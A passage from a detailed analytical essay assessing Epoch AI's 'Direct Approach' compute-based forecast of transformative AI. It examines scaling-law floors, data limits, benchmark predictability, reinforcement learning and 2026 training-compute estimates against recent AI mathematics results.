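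Henighan and colleagues had evidence for the match in a much simpler case, images of 8 by 8 pixels. They fitted the floor once against model size and once against compute, and got 3.12 and 3.13. Models with a billion parameters were close to that floor. For procedurally generated mathematics problems, however, the two fits gave floors of 0.28 and 0.14. An estimate of the floor, E, is trustworthy when models have nearly reached it, and language models are not known to have done so.

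The entropy also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor is given. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated Shannon's guessing game with four language models instead of people. On web text, the models' average surprisal was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, while on poetry it seemed to reach a plateau. Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at around 100 characters. A typical scientific paper has about 25,000 characters, more than twice the length these tests covered.

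If a human author's choice of words depends on text too far back for the model to see, a judge who reads the whole paper can use that dependence to tell the human's writing from the model's. The model's real gap is then larger than its training loss suggests, and the requirement is higher. Even a small effect would matter, because the target of 0.0044 nats per token is only about 0.0014 bits per character.

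Researchers disagree about whether the entropy per character falls to zero with unlimited context. Scheibner and colleagues consider their results consistent with an old conjecture that it does. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fitted a formula with a floor to results from the same four models and got a floor between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character on web text. With one of the models, the floor was 0.69 for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so it is unclear whether the observed trends describe language itself or only the text lengths tested so far.

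Comparing current models doesn't settle the question either. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated the losses of published models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, with a short context of 512 bytes. The best model it tested, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638. The paper tried both numbers as the floor, since the data allow either. They differ by about 0.14 nats per token, roughly thirty times the target gap. If the floor is just below Kimi's loss, the threshold could be close, but if the floor is near 0.593, most of the distance to the threshold remains.

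One reader of Barnett's post suggested that some irreducible loss might become reducible once a model can observe the world. For example, nobody can predict the result of a new experiment from earlier text alone, but a scientist who has run the experiment knows it. The reader suspected that training on whatever data produces human-level reasoning would follow a different scaling law. Barnett agreed that it might, and said he had no scaling data for a more suitable dataset, such as one made up of scientific tasks.

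### Can theory supply the exponents?

If someone could derive the exponents from the structure of language, forecasters would not have to rely on a fit to small models. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did this for the data exponent. Their argument has three steps:

1. Tokens that are further apart are less correlated. At a distance of n tokens, the correlation falls roughly as n^(−b).
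2. A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about 1/√P, which hides weaker correlations. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2b)).
3. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token is above its final value by an amount that falls as n^(−γ).

Together, these imply that the loss gap falls as P^(−γ/(2b)). On TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which predict an exponent of 0.185. On Wikipedia articles, they were γ = 0.265 and b = 0.94, which predict 0.141. Models trained on the two collections matched these predictions, with no constants adjusted to fit.

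Both exponents are much lower than the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla law, so they would raise the compute requirement. If the data term fell with an exponent of 0.141 from Chinchilla's scale onwards, and the rest of the refitted law stayed the same, the worked example would need about 5 × 10^38 FLOP, six orders of magnitude more. I would not put much weight on that number, because the models in these experiments could use only a few tens of tokens of context, and Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and very long contexts.

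The theory also affects how to count algorithmic progress. If the exponent depends only on the text, a better architecture of the same broad kind lowers the whole curve without making it steeper, which would support Epoch's treatment of better algorithms as a multiplier on compute. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open the possibility that a new kind of architecture could have a larger exponent, which would greatly reduce high compute requirements.

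*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) offers another explanation, deriving the power law from the way new words keep appearing as a text gets longer, though it depends on idealised assumptions. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) observed power laws even in models trained on random walks through graphs, where the data had no such pattern. Until the cause is settled, these theories give no reason to prefer one requirement over another.

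### Running out of text

Under the refitted law, the best use of 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP is to train a model with about 2 × 10^15 parameters on about 2.3 × 10^16 tokens. That is roughly 200 times fewer tokens than under the published law, but still about 1,500 times the 15 trillion that some recent models were trained on.

A larger model can only partly make up for a shortage of text, because the data term doesn't depend on the model's size. With 15 trillion tokens, the refitted data term is 0.032 nats, so even an infinitely large model would have at least that large a gap. With a slowdown factor of 53, that model's k-performance would be about 2,950 tokens, or half a scientific paper. Ten times the text would raise this to about 6,900 tokens, slightly more than one paper. Reaching the 21,000 tokens in the worked example would take at least 3.2 × 10^15 tokens of training text, however large the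 model.

If developers can't find that much, no amount of physical compute is enough, and the forecast depends on substitutes for new text, such as training on the same text several times. Videau and colleagues mention earlier work that handles repetition within the Chinchilla law by converting repeated tokens into an effective number of new ones. The less a model learns from a repeated token compared with a new one, the more repetition raises the compute requirement.

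*Chinchilla Scaling* cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality data. Selecting better text could therefore ease the shortage, but it would also change the text on which the developer measures the loss, and so change the floor and the exponents. Henighan and colleagues found that the compute exponent was 0.19 for images of 8 by 8 pixels and 0.10 for images of 32 by 32, so a change of data can matter more than the whole Chinchilla correction. Epoch assumed that the scaling law for general text also holds for scientific papers. If the loss on papers falls more slowly, the compute requirement is higher than the estimate from any of the Chinchilla fits.

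## Does reaching the threshold show that a model can do the work?

Even if a forecaster knew the loss curve exactly and a developer trained a model to the required loss gap, the forecaster would still need a reason to think that the model could do science. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as capable as the expert. The same assumption underlies the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game.

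### An argument that works in one direction

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett argues that if no judge can tell a model's papers from scientists' papers, the model is no worse than scientists at any part of their work. If it were worse at some part, its papers would show traces of that weakness, and a judge could use those traces to pick them out. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a model that generates long, original programs resembling those on the code-sharing site GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether they run. They argue that such a model must in some functional sense have learned to program.

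A model can excel at a task without passing for a person, so the compute requirement is only an upper bound. Barnett calls it a soft upper bound, and it could prove too low if the scaling law breaks down.

Sempere's *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound and recommends making this clearer to readers. Barnett also listed the use of an upper bound among the method's weaknesses, acknowledging that the bound might be far above the true requirement, which could make the method fairly useless.

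### What a small loss gap permits

Barnett's argument is strictly valid only for a loss gap of zero and a judge who misses nothing. The Direct Approach relaxes both conditions, and we can calculate how much incompetence this lets through. Take any flaw that a paper either has or doesn't have, such as a wrong main result. If a fraction a of human papers and a fraction b of the model's papers have the flaw, the KL divergence added up over a whole paper must be at least

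a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

If 10% of human papers and 90% of the model's are wrong, the difference in error rates can add as little as 1.76 nats of divergence. With a slowdown factor of 53, the threshold for a typical paper of 5,600 tokens allows a total divergence of 53 × 1.76, or 93 nats, so the wrong results can account for less than 2% of the total. A model could therefore reach the loss threshold and still get nine papers in ten wrong, provided that people find its errors as hard to notice as the other differences between its writing and human writing.

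The loss would have to be much lower to rule this out by itself. If 90% of human papers are right, guaranteeing that at least 80% of the model's papers are right would require a total divergence below 0.037 nats, about 2,500 times smaller. On the published Chinchilla curve, that would take 22 orders of magnitude more compute.

Real models are unlikely to be this bad. People checking a paper look harder for wrong results than for odd wording, and much of a model's gap comes from names, style and obscure facts that have little to do with sound reasoning. If the remaining gap is nearly all style, the model was competent long before it reached the threshold. Only experiments can establish how ability changes as the loss falls.

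### Scientific text and science

Several readers of Barnett's post doubted that a model of text could stand in for a scientist. One pointed out that loss differs between domains, so a curve for random web pages may not apply to scientific papers. Barnett had already warned in the post that the Chinchilla law, which comes from internet text and one class of models, might be a poor guide to how hard scientific reasoning is to learn. Fitting a new curve to scientific data might not be enough either. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that the loss of chemical language models fell steadily as model size, data or compute grew, but their performance varied a lot from task to task.

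The same reader objected that an important new paper goes beyond all previous papers, so it isn't a sample from their distribution. A model that matched the distribution perfectly might only be good at rehashing what people already know. Barnett called this a good point, but replied that he wanted to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, not to copy its training text exactly. He added that GPT-3.5 could already write original poetry. Poetry is weak evidence that models can go beyond their training text, because a poem doesn't have to be true. The research results that AI systems produced in 2026 are much better evidence, but developers had trained those systems to do more than imitate.

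Another reader borrowed AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's distinction between knowing how to do many things and being able to figure out something one doesn't know how to do. Loss mixes the two, because a model can lower it by memorising facts or by learning to reason. The reader suggested instead giving a model only the information Newton had before he found his laws of motion, and checking whether it came up with equivalent ones. This test would measure the right ability, but forecasters would have nothing to extrapolate until some model started to succeed.

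Barnett conceded the most to the objection that scientists have to run experiments and can't just read about them. He answered that he was mainly trying to predict when language models could reason as well as humans over long sequences, and that such models might not have a large scientific or economic effect straight away. His post had assumed that transformative AI would follow once high-quality AI thinkers existed. He called this assumption questionable and hoped to study it by combining his method with Tom Davidson's takeoff model.

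On this reading, the threshold marks the arrival of a capable thinker rather than of transformative AI. The forecast date may be too late, because imitation is an inefficient way to produce such a thinker, or too early, because the thinker would still need time to change the world. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Which abilities appear at which loss?

Gwern Branwen had made a more general complaint in 2021, when Barnett posted a graph of record perplexities on Penn Treebank and argued that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that GPT-3's importance had nothing to do with its perplexity, and that nobody could have known beforehand that a model with a loss of 0.80 bits per character would be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.95 was a toy. Gwern added that nobody could tell from the trend when a model would learn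 new tasks from a few examples, solve a particular benchmark or be able to hack computers. Gwern suspected the overall curve was smooth only because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each with its own plateaus and breakthroughs.

Barnett answered that researchers were studying how perplexity relates to performance on tasks. He accepted that some abilities, possibly including arithmetic, might jump while perplexity fell smoothly, but expected these to be much rarer than abilities that improved steadily. As an example of steady improvement, he cited a Google chatbot for which human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were had tracked perplexity almost linearly. He also found it a bit suspicious that only the abilities that supposedly jumped were hard to measure.

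Gwern's complaint is less damaging to the Direct Approach than it first appears, because he allowed that perplexity could show that a model had reached human level, which is the point the Direct Approach tries to locate. But the compute requirement is an upper bound, so transformative AI may well arrive at a higher loss, on the part of the curve that Gwern said nobody could interpret.

### Predicting test scores

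Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested how far ahead a forecaster can predict scores on two broad benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. The study covered models of 36 sizes from 11 architectures, whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. It calculated each model's loss from its size and training data, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to benchmark score. It then left out the models with the lowest losses, refitted the curve, and compared the predicted scores for those models with their real scores.

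Predictions of overall scores one order of magnitude of compute ahead were off by 6 percentage points on average. The error grew for predictions further ahead, and the method needed models that had already made some progress on the test. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict. Errors were below 10% for more than half of the tasks, but some predictions were far off, partly because abilities can emerge suddenly.

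The fitted curve put human-level performance on BIG-Bench, a score of 80%, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly six orders of magnitude below the 10^32 FLOP in the central case for transformative AI. Much of this difference must come from BIG-Bench being easier than scientific research, but the difference also shows that models can gain a lot of ability well before they reach the Direct Approach's threshold.

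*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, got worse, or rose and fell.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. CoQA tests how well models answer questions in a conversation, and the researchers compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4. The RedPajama models improved sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models improved sooner when it was measured on computer code. Results also differed between research groups. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one group's study but rose and fell in another's, which used a different setup with fewer answer choices.

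These findings are compatible with Epoch's because, as Gwern had suggested, an average over many tasks can be smooth even when individual tasks are not. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the same distinction and argues that average loss similarly hides which tokens a model has become better at predicting. Its neural network, which uses the losses on individual tokens, predicted scores on 66 tasks 44% better than the usual curves did.

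A smooth trend in the average score only partly supports a forecast of automated science. A scientist needs many abilities at once, and a model that lacks one of them may be unable to finish the work, however high its average score.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Some of the irregularity comes from the way tests turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this process on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with five families of models. For each question, they measured how strongly the score correlated with training compute at three stages:

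1. They started with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.
2. They then compared the right answer only with the other options listed. The correlation was above 0.75 for just 40% of questions.
3. Finally, they counted an answer as correct if the right option had the highest probability. This weakened the correlations further.

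Most of the predictability is lost at the second stage, because the score there also depends on the probabilities of a few specific wrong answers. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model is twice as likely to produce the right answer, but its score on this question falls from 1 to 0.

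Multiple-choice tests may therefore make ability look less predictable than it is. But research requires a model to produce its own answers, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, found that scores on such tasks were also hard to predict far ahead. They tested Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school maths problems and 128 competition problems. For each number of attempts per problem, they fitted

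−ln(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where C is training compute, the pass rate is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and E₀, C₀ and α are fitted constants. They then hid the larger models and tried to predict the pass rate of the largest, which had taken about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

The forecasts were reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the limit was about one and a half orders of magnitude. Going from the 10^25 FLOP runs of 2023 to 10^32 FLOP means extrapolating across seven orders of magnitude.

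The fitted curve also shows how such forecasts can fail. For a single attempt at the school problems, the fitted floor, E₀, was about 2, which would cap the pass rate at e^(−2), or 14%, however much compute a developer used. Later models have far exceeded that rate. The floor disappeared from the fit with around 100 attempts or more.

The researchers got more stable results when they predicted the pass rate from the probability that a model gave to written reference solutions. The fitted constants barely changed even when the fit included only models trained with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. However, the forecasts were no more accurate overall. A forecaster using this relationship would also still have to predict the probability that a model nobody had trained would give to the reference solutions.

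### When does equal loss mean equal ability?

Lukas Finnveden's 2020 forecast assumed that two models with the same loss do equally well on tests, regardless of how they reached that loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and limit it to models trained on the same data. They cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that the correspondence holds for such models across changes in scale, architecture, training settings and how text is split into tokens.

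Their experiments suggest that careless tuning makes small models look less predictable than they are. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each model size, they could not fit a scaling law reliably. With 256 combinations, they fit an accurate one using models with as few as 4 million parameters. But they warn that small errors build up when a forecaster extrapolates the loss.

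The correspondence between loss and test results largely disappears among models from different developers, which do not share their training data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on 10 million tokens of web text, then compared this ranking with the models' results on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

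They did much better by giving each model solutions written by stronger models and examining its predictions token by token. A combination of measures, such as how often the model's top prediction matched the solution on rare tokens, raised the correlation to 0.81 on tests the researchers had not used to choose the combination. More relevant text was not enough by itself, since a loss calculated on expert reasoning, with more weight on tokens the expert model was confident about, reached only 0.33.

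The Direct Approach's loss threshold is therefore most meaningful within a series of models with the same data and training method, such as the 2022 models behind the Chinchilla law. A forecaster could compare today's models using Patel's measure instead of web loss, but it only ranks them. It has no counterpart to the stopping formula, so there is no obvious value at which a model could replace a scientist.

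### Training on results instead of text

Developers also trained the models in Patel's comparison differently after the prediction stage, which is known as pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can substantially change a model's performance even when pretraining compute stays the same.

Since 2024, the most important kind of later training has been reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the steps that led to right answers more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Users can then get better answers by letting the model reason for longer, which uses more run-time compute.

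Longer reasoning leaves the pretraining loss unchanged, and reinforcement learning can make a model worse at predicting human text. Suppose that experts choose the right next step in a proof 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, and that a model has learned exactly these odds. Its loss gap at this step is zero. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to choose the right step 99% of the time. Its gap on human text becomes

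0.7 × ln(0.7/0.99) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.01) = 0.78 nats

The model now makes one thirtieth as many errors, but an ideal judge could usually recognise it after seven such steps because it is right too often. Seven right steps in a row are about 11 times as likely from the model as from an expert, which is enough for 90% confidence. Its k-performance has therefore fallen sharply even though its ability has improved.

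A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring the loss before reinforcement learning starts. But that loss does not describe the system people use, and a model's ability at a given loss depends on how much reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning are added later.

### How much ability comes from later training?

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the size of these gains from graphs that OpenAI and other developers had published. On AIME, a mathematics competition, using 100 times as much run-time compute typically raised a reasoning model's score from about 20% to 80%. The same improvement took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord combined this with two earlier estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in run-time compute is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in training compute. He concluded that a developer would need a 1,000,000-fold increase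 in reinforcement learning compute to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers had started with so little of it. Ord thought they had already increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion, this was equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which takes about two years in Epoch's central case. On the Chinchilla curves, a hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the loss gap, so a model with this reinforcement learning would perform about as well as a model with half its loss gap that was trained only to predict text.

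Ord expected that further gains from reinforcement learning would soon require much more total compute. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI appeared to have used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responded that the data on reinforcement learning are limited, and that developers have probably made it considerably more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 graphs and Ord's main estimates come from a single competition. AI models have also continued to improve quickly since he wrote.

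Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of AI ability had clearly sped up, apparently from around the release of the first reasoning models. But the measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere. One of Barnett's readers had predicted something like this in 2023, expecting code and mathematics to move ahead of other fields because developers could cheaply let a model act in them and learn from the consequences. Experiments that take months and produce ambiguous results offer much less such training.

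Pretraining compute has also become a worse guide to which model is better. An article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but that GPT-6 probably won't.

The Direct Approach could treat these gains as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI already counts the first reasoning models as software progress. But counting the gains this way would change what the threshold means. Effective compute of 10^32 FLOP originally meant that a model could pass for a human scientist over some length of text. It would now mean that the model did as well on certain tests as an imitator with that much compute would have done, and this equivalence may hold in mathematics but fail in biology.

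Longer reasoning also moves some of the cost from training to use. According to Ord, training the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more than training the models they started from, but their best results could take around 30 times as much compute per answer. Epoch AI's forecast dates the first affordable training run, but AI has to be widely used to be transformative. If a system is too expensive to run in large numbers, its effects could come years after its training. Epoch replied to Ord that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly, which would shorten the delay.

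### Does pretraining still set the limit?

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a small number of examples teaches a model to write out reasoning it could already do, and that no later training can produce an ability that pretraining didn't supply. If so, pretraining loss might still determine how capable a model can become.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the connection with chess, where they could control the data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

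Models with lower loss on human games before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles afterwards, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the researchers used more reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games during pretraining also improved faster. The researchers found a similar pattern when they took 14 checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter language model's pretraining on mathematical text and trained each one on maths problems.

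This is good evidence that pretraining still matters, and that loss can rank models when a developer keeps the data and later training the same. It doesn't establish that a particular loss corresponds to a particular ability. Additional reinforcement learning improved the chess models' scores without changing their pretraining loss, and the best share of compute to spend on it grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the smallest model in that comparison. The Chinchilla law doesn't cover the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

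The chess models also give mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the earlier model had rated below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. When the larger models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning barely improved their success rate, which suggests that they could already find many of the solutions without it.

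A model can be capable of solving a problem in principle but succeed too rarely to be useful. Suppose a problem has 40 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a trillion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will solve the problem about once in eight attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the model could do the work only after the reinforcement learning. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a very low loss because it should make a model reliable over long sequences, but reinforcement learning can improve that reliability while the loss is still above their threshold.

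## How do the forecasts compare with what has happened and with other methods?

By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades without success, and they were doing a growing share of the research at AI companies. No developer had trained a model with anywhere near 10^32 FLOP, Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI, let alone the 10^35 FLOP of the worked example. To judge the Direct Approach by this record, we need to know how much effective compute developers have reached and whether the forecasts were about the ability to solve open problems.

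### The largest training runs

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies them as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. If OpenAI got 40% of that speed in practice, then

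100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 to 10.4 million seconds = 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP

Training with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast, would raise the figure to about 2 × 10^27. A 90-day run at 30% of full speed would lower it to 6 × 10^26. The length of the run is the weakest input, because Infobae gives no source for it.

A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* reached a similar figure from electricity use. In late 2025, 300 megawatts could power about 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which together do 4 × 10^20 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Three months at 40% of that speed comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which the commenter thought reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. Extending fivefold annual growth from Epoch AI's starting point in 2023 gives 3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026. The largest run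 that Epoch lists, Grok 4, used less, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but xAI released it in July 2025. The calculations below use 10^27 FLOP, which could be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction.

This figure covers only the final training run, as the Direct Approach requires. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Part of a final run goes to reinforcement learning, which the Chinchilla law doesn't cover. If Astra's run was split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as Grok 4's appears to have been, only half of the 10^27 FLOP went into lowering the loss.

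Infobae estimates that Astra's training run cost $500 million to $1 billion, by multiplying the chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip. With its current growth rates, Epoch's interactive model gives a cost of $0.9 billion to $2.5 billion for the largest run of 2026. The slower rates used until October 2023 would have given $150 million to $425 million. If Astra was the largest run, spending falls between the two ranges or just inside the higher one.

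### How much is that in 2023 terms?

Barnett's figure of 10^32 FLOP assumes 2023 algorithms, and the worked example's 10^35 FLOP assumes 2022 algorithms. Comparing a 2026 training run with these figures means multiplying its compute by the gain from three or four years of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues measured a 2.8-fold gain per year, which compounds to a factor of 22 over three years, so 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

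The table repeats this for the earlier rates and for a newer rate of about 3.5-fold from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | 2023 terms (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude short of 10^32 | 2022 terms (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude short of 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's interactive model | 1.8-fold | 6 × 10^27 | 4.2 | 1 × 10^28 | 7.0 |
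| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 9 × 10^27 | 4.0 | 2 × 10^28 | 6.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 2 × 10^28 | 3.7 | 6 × 10^28 | 6.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 4 × 10^28 | 3.4 | 1.5 × 10^29 | 5.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 × 10^29 | 2.7 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4.9 |
| Epoch's 2026 review | 10-fold | 10^30 | 2.0 | 10^31 | 4.0 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 4 × 10^30 to 2 × 10^32 | 1.4 to none | 7 × 10^31 to 1 × 10^34 | 3.2 to 0.9 |

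If the size of the run were wrong by a factor of three, every row would move by half an order of magnitude. The choice of algorithmic rate matters far more, but only the top of MIRI's range puts developers past 10^32, and no rate puts them past 10^35. On the first three rows, which best suit a forecast based on loss, developers still have about four orders of magnitude to go. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a developer would reach 10^32 around 2030 if training runs keep growing fivefold a year.

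Epoch's model has forecast its inputs fairly well. Its central case puts effective compute in 2026 at 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, about three times the figure in the first row, which assumes the same rate of algorithmic progress. That error of half an order of magnitude is small, given that effective compute grew by more than two orders of magnitude over the three years.

We can also convert the compute reached by 2026 into a length of text. Suppose developers have reached 6 × 10^28 FLOP in 2022 terms and the judge has a slowdown factor of 53. K-performance is then about 2,300 tokens with the published Chinchilla constants, less than half a typical scientific paper, and about 4,600 tokens with the corrected constants, or four fifths of a paper. On the corrected curve, a whole paper of 5,600 tokens takes 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, about three times what developers have reached. A forecaster who considered one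 paper long enough would therefore say that the threshold is months away, or that developers passed it this year if algorithms have improved slightly faster than Ho and colleagues found.

To test this prediction, judges would have to read text from the pretrained version of a model such as Astra, before reinforcement learning changed how it writes, and OpenAI has not released such a version. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's forecast for offering no intermediate milestones that people could check, but in practice their own forecast has the same weakness.

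### Open problems in mathematics

AI's recent results in mathematics came much earlier than most researchers expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents two further results on the gaps between prime numbers and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult problems.

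These systems do research mathematics with about six orders of magnitude less effective compute, calculated at Ho and colleagues' rate, than the worked example requires. This is consistent with Barnett and Besiroglu's description of their requirement as an upper bound, but only weakly supports it, since any large enough requirement would also be consistent with this result. The bound would be wrong if a model reached the required loss and still couldn't do science. No model has reached that loss, so the bound is untested.

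The results show that the bound is loose, at least for mathematics. Epoch reduced it from 10^35 to about 10^32, or three orders of magnitude, when the reduction should have been about six. Counting reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress, at tenfold a year, reduces the excess from six orders of magnitude to four, which is still more than Epoch allowed for. The one-paper threshold on the corrected curve is much closer to the compute that developers used. That may be a coincidence, because Astra did not learn to solve open problems by imitating papers more and more exactly.

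Astra also uses much of its compute after training. According to Infobae, a main agent proposes a hypothesis for a difficult task, and other agents test alternatives and check the results in parallel. The Direct Approach does not account for this compute. A fair comparison would include all the compute a developer uses to get a result, which would make the gap between the bound and the actual requirement somewhat smaller.

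Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can check a proof. Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, much less on the biology and chemistry tests that OpenAI reports than in mathematics. Scores rose from 83% to 98% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, from 32.3% to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro and from 47.4% to 49.3% on MedChemBench. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI also describes a modest role for Astra in laboratory science, where it can inspect data in specialised software so that researchers can judge the evidence and decide what to investigate next. Epoch chose the automation of science as a likely transformative task, and that has happened in part of one science.

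Outsiders find it hard to tell how much AI research is automated. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider this automation the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest forecasters with longer timelines should revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research. But they think only developers can measure the share well, and that competition and fear of regulation may keep developers from publishing it.

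### Output and employment

Mathematical proofs do not amount to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Barnett gave the term a testable definition in May 2023, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. The year of transformative AI is the first in which any of three things happens:

- World product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
- World energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.
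- Fewer than one billion people remain alive.

The second condition covers growth that economic statistics miss, and the third covers a catastrophe. None of the conditions is close to being met. A 30% increase in world product from its 2023 level would add more than $30 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, less than 0.1% of world product. Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, but if it did so by a factor of hundreds, the difference would be visible somewhere.

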